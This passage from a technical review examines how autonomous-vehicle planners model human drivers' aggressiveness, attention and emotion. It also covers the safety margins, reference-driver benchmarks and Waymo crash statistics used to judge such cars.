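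Siebinga and colleagues fitted the risk limits to the same merges they used to judge the model, and set ten other parameters by hand. The match therefore shows that the model can describe these drivers, but not that it can predict new ones. Each driver also kept the same partner throughout, so a driver who never reacted might have had a high tolerance for risk, or might have learned that their partner always gave way.

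The risk limit would also be hard to estimate on the road. When a driver acts, the perceived risk has exceeded their limit, but the strength of their response doesn't indicate by how much. An autonomous car that meets a driver once, on a ramp, could determine little more than whether the limit was above or below one value.

### Is aggressiveness one thing?

Describing a driver with one aggressiveness number assumes that people who drive fast also follow closely and change lanes boldly. Sunberg and Kochenderfer chose the correlations between these habits rather than measuring them. Cheung and colleagues found a common factor, but they derived it from viewers' impressions of other people's driving.

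Kondyli and Kummetha (2022), in *Modeling Driver Behavior and Aggressiveness Using Biobehavioral Methods*, measured the driving itself. They recruited 90 people for car-following tasks in a simulator at the University of Kansas and sorted the 80 with usable data into two groups. The sorting used each driver's shortest time gap, highest speed and highest jerk, which is how abruptly acceleration changes. The table gives group averages:

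| | Calmer group (36 drivers) | More aggressive group (44 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time gap | 1.12 s | 0.67 s |
| Highest speed | 35.7 m/s | 37.1 m/s |
| Highest jerk | 4.3 m/s³ | 8.2 m/s³ |
| Hardest acceleration | 0.8 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² |
| Hardest braking | 2.6 m/s² | 4.5 m/s² |
| Age | 27 | 34 |

The measures in the first three rows defined the groups, so those rows can't show that the habits go together, even though the differences look like a single trait. Acceleration and braking weren't used to sort the drivers, but both are closely related to jerk. The groups' highest speeds differed by only 4%. The tasks involved following another car, so the results don't cover lane changes.

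Questionnaires gave only weak support for a common trait. Drivers' self-reported speeds had a correlation of 0.36 with their highest speeds in the simulator, which accounts for 13% of the variation. The correlation for following gaps was 0.21, which was not statistically significant. Kondyli and Kummetha suggest that drivers know their speed better than their following gap because the dashboard displays it.

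One personality result points towards a link between speed and close following. People who scored higher for personal distress, a tendency to feel anxious in tense situations, drove faster in the two most difficult tasks and followed more closely in three of the six. In the one task where both effects appeared, distress had a correlation of 0.26 with speed and −0.36 with following distance. If distress were the only thing connecting the two habits, the correlation between driving fast and following closely would be about 0.26 × 0.36, or 0.09, far below the 0.75 in Sunberg and Kochenderfer's intermediate case. With so many questionnaires and tasks, some correlations of this size would turn up by chance.

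Kondyli and Kummetha found that their two groups' questionnaire answers did not differ substantially, and concluded that self-reports can't replace driving data. Few studies have tested whether drivers' speed, gap and lane-change habits are correlated. Drone recordings are poorly suited to testing this because the average HighD track lasts 14 seconds, which is rarely long enough to observe all three of a driver's preferred speed on an open road, steady gap and lane-change behaviour.

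### What heart rate adds to the IDM

The Kansas study also recorded heart rate, brain activity, pupil size and gaze, to see whether accounting for a driver's mental state could improve the IDM. Kondyli and Kummetha introduced a factor $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, that multiplies the desired speed $v_0$ and divides the time gap $T$. A driver under strain would have a lower $\alpha$, and so drive more slowly and leave more room. They calculated $\alpha$ from measures of mental workload, alertness and situational awareness, whether the driver was distracted, and the speed of the car ahead.

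The formula accounted for 17% of the variation in $\alpha$ in the calmer group and 20.5% in the more aggressive one. The speed of the car ahead accounted for nearly all of that. Distraction contributed about 1%, and the measures of mental state contributed almost nothing, although the very large number of observations made them statistically significant.

The new model's typical speed error was about 8% of the range of speeds, compared with about 30% for the ordinary IDM, but errors in acceleration hardly changed. Speed errors probably fell because the formula mostly sets the driver's desired speed just above the leader's, which is bound to help when the task is to follow the leader. With the fitted values for the calmer group, for example, the adjusted desired speed is 26.5 m/s behind a car travelling at 25 m/s and 30.7 m/s behind one travelling at 30 m/s. The improvement is therefore little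 evidence that heart rate or alertness matters.

Distraction lowers $\alpha$ by about 3%, so the simulated driver slows slightly and leaves a slightly longer time gap. This represents a driver compensating for distraction, but not reacting late.

### Does a disposition stay the same?

Even an accurate estimate of a driver becomes less useful if the driver's behaviour changes. *Emotional Impacts on Driver Behavior*, a Virginia Tech study of car following, found that behaviour varies between drivers, between periods of following and within a single period.

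Al-Haideri, Ismail and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Safety-Relevant Dimension of Driver Behaviour*, modelled changes from moment to moment at a German roundabout. Their drivers are in a neutral state, in which they follow their route, or a defensive one, in which they concentrate on avoiding a collision. If $\tau_c$ is the time in seconds until a collision with the most threatening vehicle, assuming that nobody changes speed or direction, the probability of the defensive state is

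$$P(\text{defensive}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-W}}, \qquad W = \frac{13.77}{1+\tau_c} - 3.54.$$

| Time to collision | Probability of defensive state |
|---|---|
| 1 s | 97% |
| 2 s | 74% |
| 3 s | 47% |
| 5 s | 22% |
| 10 s | 9% |

Across 8,813 observations of cars on converging paths, the average probability was 43.5%. A model with two states fitted the data clearly better than a model with one, even after allowing for the extra parameters. This is reasonable evidence that drivers follow different rules in calm and threatening moments.

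The model does not include lasting driver traits, so its results are not evidence against them. It gives any two drivers with the same time to collision the same chance of being defensive. The researchers tried to include each driver's previous state, but the estimation failed, so the model treats each second independently. It would therefore average together an aggressive driver who rarely becomes defensive and a nervous one who often does.

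Nobody can observe a defensive state directly, so Al-Haideri and colleagues checked the neutral one. They used it to predict where cars with no other traffic nearby would be a second later. The average error was 5.3 metres, compared with 5.1 metres for a model fitted to such cars. The neutral state therefore generalizes well to new conditions, but an error of about a car's length after one second is too large for planning a merge. Part of the error probably comes from representing possible positions as cells of a coarse grid.

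Emotion could also change how someone drives within a few seconds. *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) starts from a theory that people choose actions to reach outcomes they prefer and to reduce uncertainty. It calculates two emotional quantities for a simulated driver, valence and arousal. Valence is how much better or worse things look than the driver expected. Arousal depends on uncertainty about whether there will be a collision, and is highest when the chance of one is 50%.

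In one scenario, an oncoming car swerves into the driver's lane, and in the other, a car ignores a give-way sign. Both times valence falls and arousal rises, a combination the researchers label anger. When the other car at the junction obeys the sign, the driver stays calm. Oddly, the model's arousal falls just before an unavoidable crash, because the outcome is no longer in doubt.

Schumann and colleagues haven't compared these emotions with human data, and in their model anger has no effect on driving. They cite studies in which angry drivers took more risks and behaved more selfishly, and suggest representing this by reducing the penalties for collisions and broken rules. If that is right, an autonomous car that cuts in abruptly could make a driver who would otherwise have yielded refuse to. The model wouldn't explain frustration in a long traffic jam, though, because it compares events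 only with what the driver expected a few seconds earlier.

### The other driver's response depends on the car

Most driver models come from recordings of people driving among other people. An autonomous car may behave differently from those people, and drivers may then respond differently to it. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) analyses a virtual-reality experiment in which 50 New Yorkers met automated cars at a junction with yield signs. The automated car matched the participant's speed on the approach so that both arrived at about the same time. One version always yielded and another never did. In a responsive version, a neural network trained on crossings between two human drivers determined when the car went.

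Adding up the trials across all the junction layouts gives these results:

| Automated car | Trials | Human crossed first |
|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 195 | 5% |
| Responsive | 200 | 58% |
| Always yields | 199 | 76% |

Much of this follows automatically, since a car that never yields will usually get through first. The last row is more surprising, because people waited for the yielding car in about a quarter of trials. They did so in 14 of the 75 trials in which they had right of way. A driver model that assumes people always take an offered gap would mispredict the trials in which people waited.

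The researchers also fitted a separate formula for each type of automated car and junction layout, which uses the two cars' positions over the previous 3 seconds to predict how hard the driver presses the accelerator or brake. In one layout, people braked when they were close to the yielding or responsive car, but accelerated when the car that never yielded went first, because it cleared the junction quickly. In another layout, where right of way was ambiguous, they accelerated earlier when they met the yielding car.

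The fit is hard to judge. Pedal use runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full acceleration), and the average squared error was below 1 for every formula. But always predicting that the driver touches neither pedal (0) would never give an error above 1, so an error below 1 is weak evidence of a good fit.

A cooperation level fitted to human traffic describes how readily people yield to human drivers. If an autonomous car backs off more often than a person would, a planner using that level may expect other drivers to yield more often than they will. This error should be smallest for a car that merges much as people do.

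The experiment shows that people respond to how a car behaves, but it had no human-driven car for comparison, so it doesn't show whether they treat a car differently because it is automated. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* used merges between two human drivers in a simulator as a baseline. Its review found that tests of planners with real people are usually brief. In one of the most thorough tests, each of 24 participants met the automated car only three times.

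### Other countries and missing labels

When IDM values fitted to American traffic fail in Germany, the cause may be differences in roads, rules or congestion as much as differences in drivers. German drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it is free, so they make many lane changes to obey this rule rather than to go faster. Siebinga and colleagues excluded changes to the right because the reward they were testing has no term for the rule. Some of the German motorways also had no speed limit.

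Studies of aggressive drivers in different countries don't separate these causes. *Modelling the effect of aggressive driver behavior on longitudinal performance measures* put 58 Indian drivers in a simulator behind a car that accelerated and braked sharply, and divided them into three levels of aggressiveness. The Kansas study used different tasks and divided its participants into two groups by comparing them with each other, so a driver classed as aggressive in one study could be average in the other.

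Data on attention are even scarcer. Drone footage can record a car's position many times a second but doesn't show whether its driver is looking at a phone. Cameras inside the car can show this, but the driver usually knows they are there and may behave better as a result. Siebinga and colleagues prefer recordings made without drivers' knowledge for this reason, but those recordings lack the labels of inattentiveness that a modeller needs. In a simulator, researchers know exactly when a driver is distracted because they cause the distraction, but a planned task on a screen may not resemble deciding to read a message in traffic.

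## What protects the car when its estimate is wrong?

If the planner mistakes a distracted driver for an attentive one, the car may pull out in front of someone who isn't going to brake. The opposite mistake is much less serious, because the car only drops back and loses a few seconds.

Suppose waiting costs the car $W$ seconds and a crash counts as $C$ seconds of delay. If the car goes, a distracted driver hits it with probability $q$ and an attentive driver always yields. With a probability $p$ that the driver is distracted, going has an expected cost of $pqC$, so the car should wait when

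$$p > \frac{W}{qC}.$$

The earlier merging example had $W = 8$, $C = 1{,}000$ and a certain collision, which put the threshold at 0.8%. A longer gap gives a distracted driver more time to look up, which raises the threshold. With invented values of $q$:

| Gap | Chance that a distracted driver hits the car | Car should wait if distraction is likelier than |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 100% | 0.8% |
| Medium | 30% | 2.7% |
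| Long | 5% | 16% |

If the driver has a 10% chance of being distracted, the car should take only the long gap. It should take the medium gap only when the chance of distraction is below a threshold, which depends heavily on how bad a crash is judged to be. If a crash counts as a day's delay, the threshold drops to 0.03%, and no filter could estimate attention that precisely from a few seconds of motion.

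Small errors in $p$ can therefore reverse the decision. Suppose the software estimates a 1% chance of distraction at the medium gap. Going then has an expected loss of 3 seconds, so the car goes. If 5% of drivers given that estimate are actually distracted, the true expected loss is 15 seconds, nearly twice the loss from waiting. Starting from a wide range of driver types makes such errors rarer but doesn't eliminate them, so engineers add protections that rely less on the estimate.

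### A limit on collision probability

A planner can reject every plan whose chance of collision exceeds a fixed limit, no matter how much time it would save. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) used a limit of 1% for a small quadcopter flying around a walking person.

To save computation, Fisac and colleagues' planner calculates the chance of a collision at each future moment and compares only the highest with the limit. This can understate a plan's total risk. A plan with a 0.8% chance of collision at each of three moments would pass, although its total risk could be as high as 2.4%. They rely on frequent replanning to correct this, because the robot can abandon a plan as the risk grows, but a car already halfway into the next lane has less freedom to do so.

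Their planner assumes that the person never reacts to the robot. That is the right assumption for a distracted driver, but a car that made it about everyone could hardly ever merge into dense traffic, where somebody has to make room. A planner that expects drivers to react needs to estimate the probability that a driver is distracted, and its limit on collision risk is only as reliable as that estimate. If a distracted driver would certainly hit the car and the software estimates the probability of distraction at 0.5%, the plan passes a 1% limit even when the true probability is 5%.

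A 1% limit is also too loose for real roads, because 100 merges at exactly that limit would result in one collision on average. A much stricter limit, though, would stop the car from using most gaps that depend on another driver's cooperation.

### Widening the forecast when a driver stops fitting the model

Fisac and colleagues also have the robot check how well its model explains the person it is watching. The model scores each action $u$ by its value to the person, $Q(u)$, and gives it the probability

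$$P(u) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(u')}}.$$

A large $\beta$ means the person almost always takes the best action, and $\beta = 0$ means every action is equally likely. Fisac and colleagues treat $\beta$ as confidence in the model and update it by Bayes' rule after each observation, whereas other researchers treat it as a measure of how rational the person is.

Suppose a model of an attentive driver beside a merging car gives slowing down a value of 0, holding speed −1 and speeding up −2. The software starts with a 90% belief in high confidence ($\beta = 3$) and 10% in low confidence ($\beta = 0.1$). The driver then holds their speed twice:

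| | Belief in high confidence | Forecast: slows down | Forecast: speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 89% | 3% |
| After holding speed once | 56% | 69% | 13% |
| After holding speed twice | 15% | 46% | 25% |

The forecast now assigns a substantial probability to the driver speeding up, even though the driver hasn't done so. This helps if the software's list of driver types has no aggressive or distracted type, because the software becomes cautious without having to identify what is wrong with its model.

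The test used 48 recorded walks by 16 people, with a simulated quadcopter flying around the walker in each. In one set of walks, people detoured around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about. The robot with adjustable confidence almost always kept a safe distance, and reached its goal sooner than robots whose confidence was fixed high or low. When people headed for a destination missing from the model, all three robots kept similar distances, but the adjustable one finished several seconds sooner. The method caused little delay because it added caution only when the model was failing. But the test covered only single pedestrians moving at about 1 metre per second, while a car on a motorway travels 25 metres in the time its software gathers one second of evidence. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026)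 aims to speed up the computation, but the software would still have to wait for evidence from the driver's behaviour.

The main weakness of this method is that it responds late to inattention. On a clear road, a driver reading a message does exactly what an attentive driver would do, so confidence in the model stays high. Confidence falls only after the driver has failed to react to something, which on the ramp is usually the autonomous car moving over.

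### Everywhere the other car could be

A reachable set contains every position that another car could physically get to by a given time. Suppose a driver at speed $v$ can accelerate at up to $a$ and brake at up to $b$. After $t$ seconds, and until the car could have stopped, the distance travelled is between

$$vt - \tfrac{1}{2}bt^2 \quad\text{and}\quad vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2.$$

For a driver at 25 m/s with $a = 2$ and $b = 8$ m/s², that stretch is 5 metres long after one second and 45 metres long after three. A planner that keeps the car out of the whole stretch doesn't need to estimate the driver's disposition, because the car is safe whether the driver is polite, aggressive or inattentive, as long as the driver stays in lane.

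The head start an autonomous car needs when it pulls in ahead of another driver depends on how far ahead its planner looks. If the car holds 25 m/s, it needs 9 metres to be safe for 3 seconds, 25 metres for 5 seconds and 100 metres for 10 seconds. The calculation never has the driver behind ease off, so the planner has to stop checking at some point. An engineer who chooses 3 seconds is in effect still making an assumption about attention, namely that the driver will have noticed the car by then.

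Engineers can shrink the sets by assuming that other drivers obey traffic rules and keep to their lanes. The planner can then use more gaps, but the guarantee doesn't cover a distracted driver who drifts across the line. Fisac and colleagues avoid the problem by applying worst-case analysis only to the quadcopter's own deviations from its planned path, and they model the person's movements probabilistically.

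### A fixed safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, states its assumption about reaction time openly. If the car behind is travelling at $v_r$ and the car ahead at $v_f$, the minimum safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

or zero if that comes out negative. The formula describes a bad case. The car ahead brakes as hard as it can, at $b_{\max}$. The driver behind accelerates at $a$ throughout a response time $\rho$, and then brakes at only $b_{\min}$.

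When an autonomous car merges ahead of a person, $\rho$ is the time the rule allows that person to notice and react. The table uses 25 m/s for both cars, with illustrative values of 2 m/s² for $a$, 4 for $b_{\min}$ and 8 for $b_{\max}$:

| Response time | Example | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Very quick reaction | 58 m |
| 1.0 s | Alert driver | 78 m |
| 1.6 s | Slow reaction | 103 m |
| 2.3 s | Slow reaction after a 0.7-second glance away | 133 m |

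The normal IDM driver leaves a 48-metre gap at this speed, so an autonomous car that followed the rule with these values could never merge between two such drivers, even if it assumed they react very quickly. Much of the required gap comes from the assumption that the two cars brake unequally. If both brake equally hard and the driver behind doesn't speed up first, the formula reduces to $v\rho$, which is 25 metres for a 1-second response and 58 metres for 2.3 seconds. Relaxing the braking assumptions would be a better way to make the rule usable than assuming that every driver is attentive.

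The formula also doesn't account for careful drivers who ease off before there is an emergency. It assumes that a driver brakes only after the response time is over, and then brakes firmly, so it requires more room than these drivers need.

Setting $\rho$ separately for each driver, at 1 second for those who seem attentive and 2.3 seconds for those who don't, would make the rule depend on the same estimate whose errors it is supposed to guard against, although it would save 55 metres whenever a driver looked attentive.

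RSS makes the driver behind responsible for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. If a driver looking at a phone comes within 10 metres of the autonomous car from behind, that driver has broken the rule, but the autonomous car can do very little about it.

### Tests with drivers the planner doesn't expect

Simulated traffic often follows the planner's own driver model, so tests should also include drivers who deviate from it. Which drivers to include depends on the planner.

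Wang and colleagues tested a merging car whose rules assume that the car on the main road will keep a constant speed. Some main-road drivers were inattentive and kept a constant speed, while others adjusted their speed to the merging car. In 800 tests across all driver types, the faster-reacting of two versions of the merging car never failed against the inattentive drivers, whose behaviour matched its assumption. It failed most often against drivers who expected no cooperation and reacted accordingly. A planner that relies on people yielding would probably be weakest against inattentive drivers instead.

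Failures can be rare, so the testing method uses the results so far to choose each new batch of tests. It fits a statistical model to the scores, then picks new cases where the predicted score is poor or very uncertain. Against the drivers who expected no cooperation, 400 tests chosen this way covered 69% as much of the failure region as 10,000 random tests did, compared with 17% for 400 random tests.

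*Study on the Impacts of Hazardous Behaviors on Autonomous Vehicle Collision Rates* (Mo, Hua and colleagues, 2023) models five kinds of dangerous driver in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They speed, drive very slowly, straddle lanes, drive as if drunk, or drive distracted. At set intervals, every 30 seconds for example, the distracted driver's car holds its last steering and pedal inputs for 1 to 3 seconds, most often about 1.5.

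In 5-minute simulations of a town with 25 to 150 vehicles, collisions increased with the number of vehicles and with the share of dangerous drivers, which ranged from 20% to 100%. Traffic with no dangerous drivers ran for two hours without a crash. When every driver was dangerous, lane-straddling drivers had 29 collisions and distracted drivers had 26. Drunk and speeding drivers had fewer, and slow drivers had the fewest.

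Distraction came second even though these drivers lose control of the car only about 5% of the time. But Mo and colleagues report collision counts rather than collisions per kilometre, and they ran each combination of traffic density and danger once. In the run they used to check the distracted behaviour, the controls froze for 10 seconds, far outside the stated range. The simulator's built-in traffic software also drove every vehicle, so the study shows that these drivers make traffic dangerous but not how well an autonomous car's planner would cope with them.

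### The attentive driver as a yardstick

Regulators and companies also need to decide which crashes an autonomous car should have avoided. A common method simulates a human driver in the car's place and checks whether that driver would have crashed. The simulated driver is always attentive, so that a car isn't excused for a crash just because a distracted person would also have crashed.

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane-keeping systems, which take over the driving for part of a trip. According to *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023), its fixed rules include a minimum following distance that depends on speed and a threshold for time to collision when another car cuts in. An annex adds two reference drivers, both of which can only brake.

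The first starts to detect a cut-in when the other car moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and it brakes only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away. The second uses fuzzy logic to predict whether the two paths will meet, then brakes in proportion to the threat.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested both reference drivers in reconstructions of 38 real near-crashes in which another car cut in and the human driver avoided a collision. The researchers excluded cases in which distraction played a part.

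| | Fixed-delay driver | Fuzzy-logic driver |
|---|---|---|
| Braked later than the person | 27 of 38 | 10 of 38 |
| Braked earlier than the person | 7 of 38 | 28 of 38 |
| Never braked | 4 of 38 | 0 |
| Median difference, when it braked | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashed | 3 | 0 |

The fixed delay of 1.15 seconds explains much of the first column. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide starts in the centre of a lane 3.5 metres wide. If it drifts sideways at 0.4 m/s, it is still just inside its lane when the reference driver is ready to brake, but at 1.2 m/s it is already 0.9 metres over the line. People react faster to a faster swerve, which the fixed delay doesn't allow for, and in all three crashes the other car was moving sideways relatively quickly. The fuzzy-logic driver tends to brake too readily instead, and once braked for a car two lanes away.

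Each fault distorts the assessment of an autonomous car. A slow reference driver makes crashes that a careful person would have avoided look unavoidable, and an overcautious one makes crashes that no person could have prevented look like the car's fault. The comparison is somewhat hard on the reference drivers, since a near-crash is by definition a crash that the person avoided. Even so, a model of a "competent and careful" driver shouldn't crash where ordinary volunteers didn't. The choice of test situations also matters. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) found that how a tester describes a situation in numbers can affect the result, and that the regulation adopts particular descriptions without further consideration.

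Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, uses a reference driver called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, explain that NIEON responds sooner when a surprising event unfolds faster, unlike the fixed-delay driver. It can also swerve, and the software tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps whichever turns out best. In reconstructions of real fatal collisions, NIEON prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk when responding to another road user's mistake. No person drives this well all the time, because everyone occasionally looks away.

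Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo compared its software with NIEON in more than 13,000 simulated emergencies. The software had to do at least as well as NIEON on both collisions and serious injuries in each of 35 groups of situations, and it passed. However, Waymo chose how quickly NIEON reacts, and Kusano and colleagues don't report how many collisions the software or NIEON had. They also reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on road testing, found that 106 involved situations the test library didn't yet cover, and added new tests.

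The tests check whether the autonomous car avoids the road user who surprised it. For inattentive drivers, the most important omission is whether someone else then runs into the car from behind because it braked hard. The tests leave this out because it would require predicting the other driver's behaviour. The collision count also excludes impacts solely to the rear of the car and any that occur while it is stationary. In one comparison, new software braked harder and earlier for a pedestrian than the previous version. Kusano and colleagues call this more conservative, which is true for the pedestrian, but a distracted driver behind the car would have more trouble stopping.

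Building a reference driver for every situation would take a great deal of work. Weber, Eckstein and colleagues needed a simulator study with 24 people to cover just one situation, a vehicle crossing from the right, in *Towards Modeling Driver Performance Within Crash-Relevant Scenarios as Virtual Reference*.

The UN's newer rules rely less on any one model. In June 2026, its vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The systems must match or exceed a competent human driver (UN News, 2026), and manufacturers must monitor how they perform on the road. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers choose how to define that driver if they explain their choice.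 This avoids fixing a poor model in law, but a manufacturer could choose a lenient one, so the protection depends largely on how closely regulators examine the explanation.

### Who hits whom

Real crashes show what happens when other drivers fail to respond. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. They read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Per mile, the differences were:

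| Type of crash | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| Waymo car hits another from behind | 91% lower |
| Another vehicle hits the Waymo car from behind | 40% lower |

Every rear-end crash between two cars has one striking car and one struck car, so human drivers as a group should be in each role about equally often. If so, these reductions mean that a Waymo car is rear-ended nearly seven times as often as it rear-ends another car. The software has almost eliminated the rear-end crashes it can prevent by itself, but has had much less effect on those that depend on the driver behind.

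The 40% reduction is still good news. It suggests that people run into Waymo's cars less often than into one another's, despite the common worry that autonomous cars cause such collisions by braking unexpectedly. The result applies only to Waymo, and it depends on how the researchers judged the written descriptions.

According to The Verge Today, the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety found that about 80% of Waymo's crashes are rear-end impacts, compared with about 30% nationally. This is hard to reconcile with the reductions that Teoh and colleagues found if both describe the same kind of crash. If 30 of every 100 human crashes were rear-end impacts, split evenly between striking and being struck, those reductions would leave about 32 crashes, of which 10, or roughly a third, would be rear-end impacts. The group probably counted many minor bumps, since it used all the crashes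 that Waymo reports to the government. Teoh and colleagues judged only 22% of the reported crashes of highly automated vehicles to be definitely or possibly serious enough for the police. A high share of rear-end impacts is also compatible with a low rate of such impacts, because the share rises whenever other kinds of crash become rarer.

Waymo's own data show a similar result for severe crashes. Over more than 220 million driverless miles, its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers (Waymo, 2026). The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, including those that inattentive people caused, so the protections seem to work well overall, although it doesn't show which of them reduced the crashes.

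None of these figures shows how many of the drivers who struck an autonomous car were inattentive. The official reports mostly describe how the vehicles moved. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September 2026, in which a Waymo car was standing at a red light in Atlanta when another car moved into its lane and hit it from behind. A passenger reported a moderate injury. The report includes the lane, the traffic light and the point of impact, but not whether the other driver was looking at the road. That driver could have been reading a message, or could have been watching the road and misjudged the distance.
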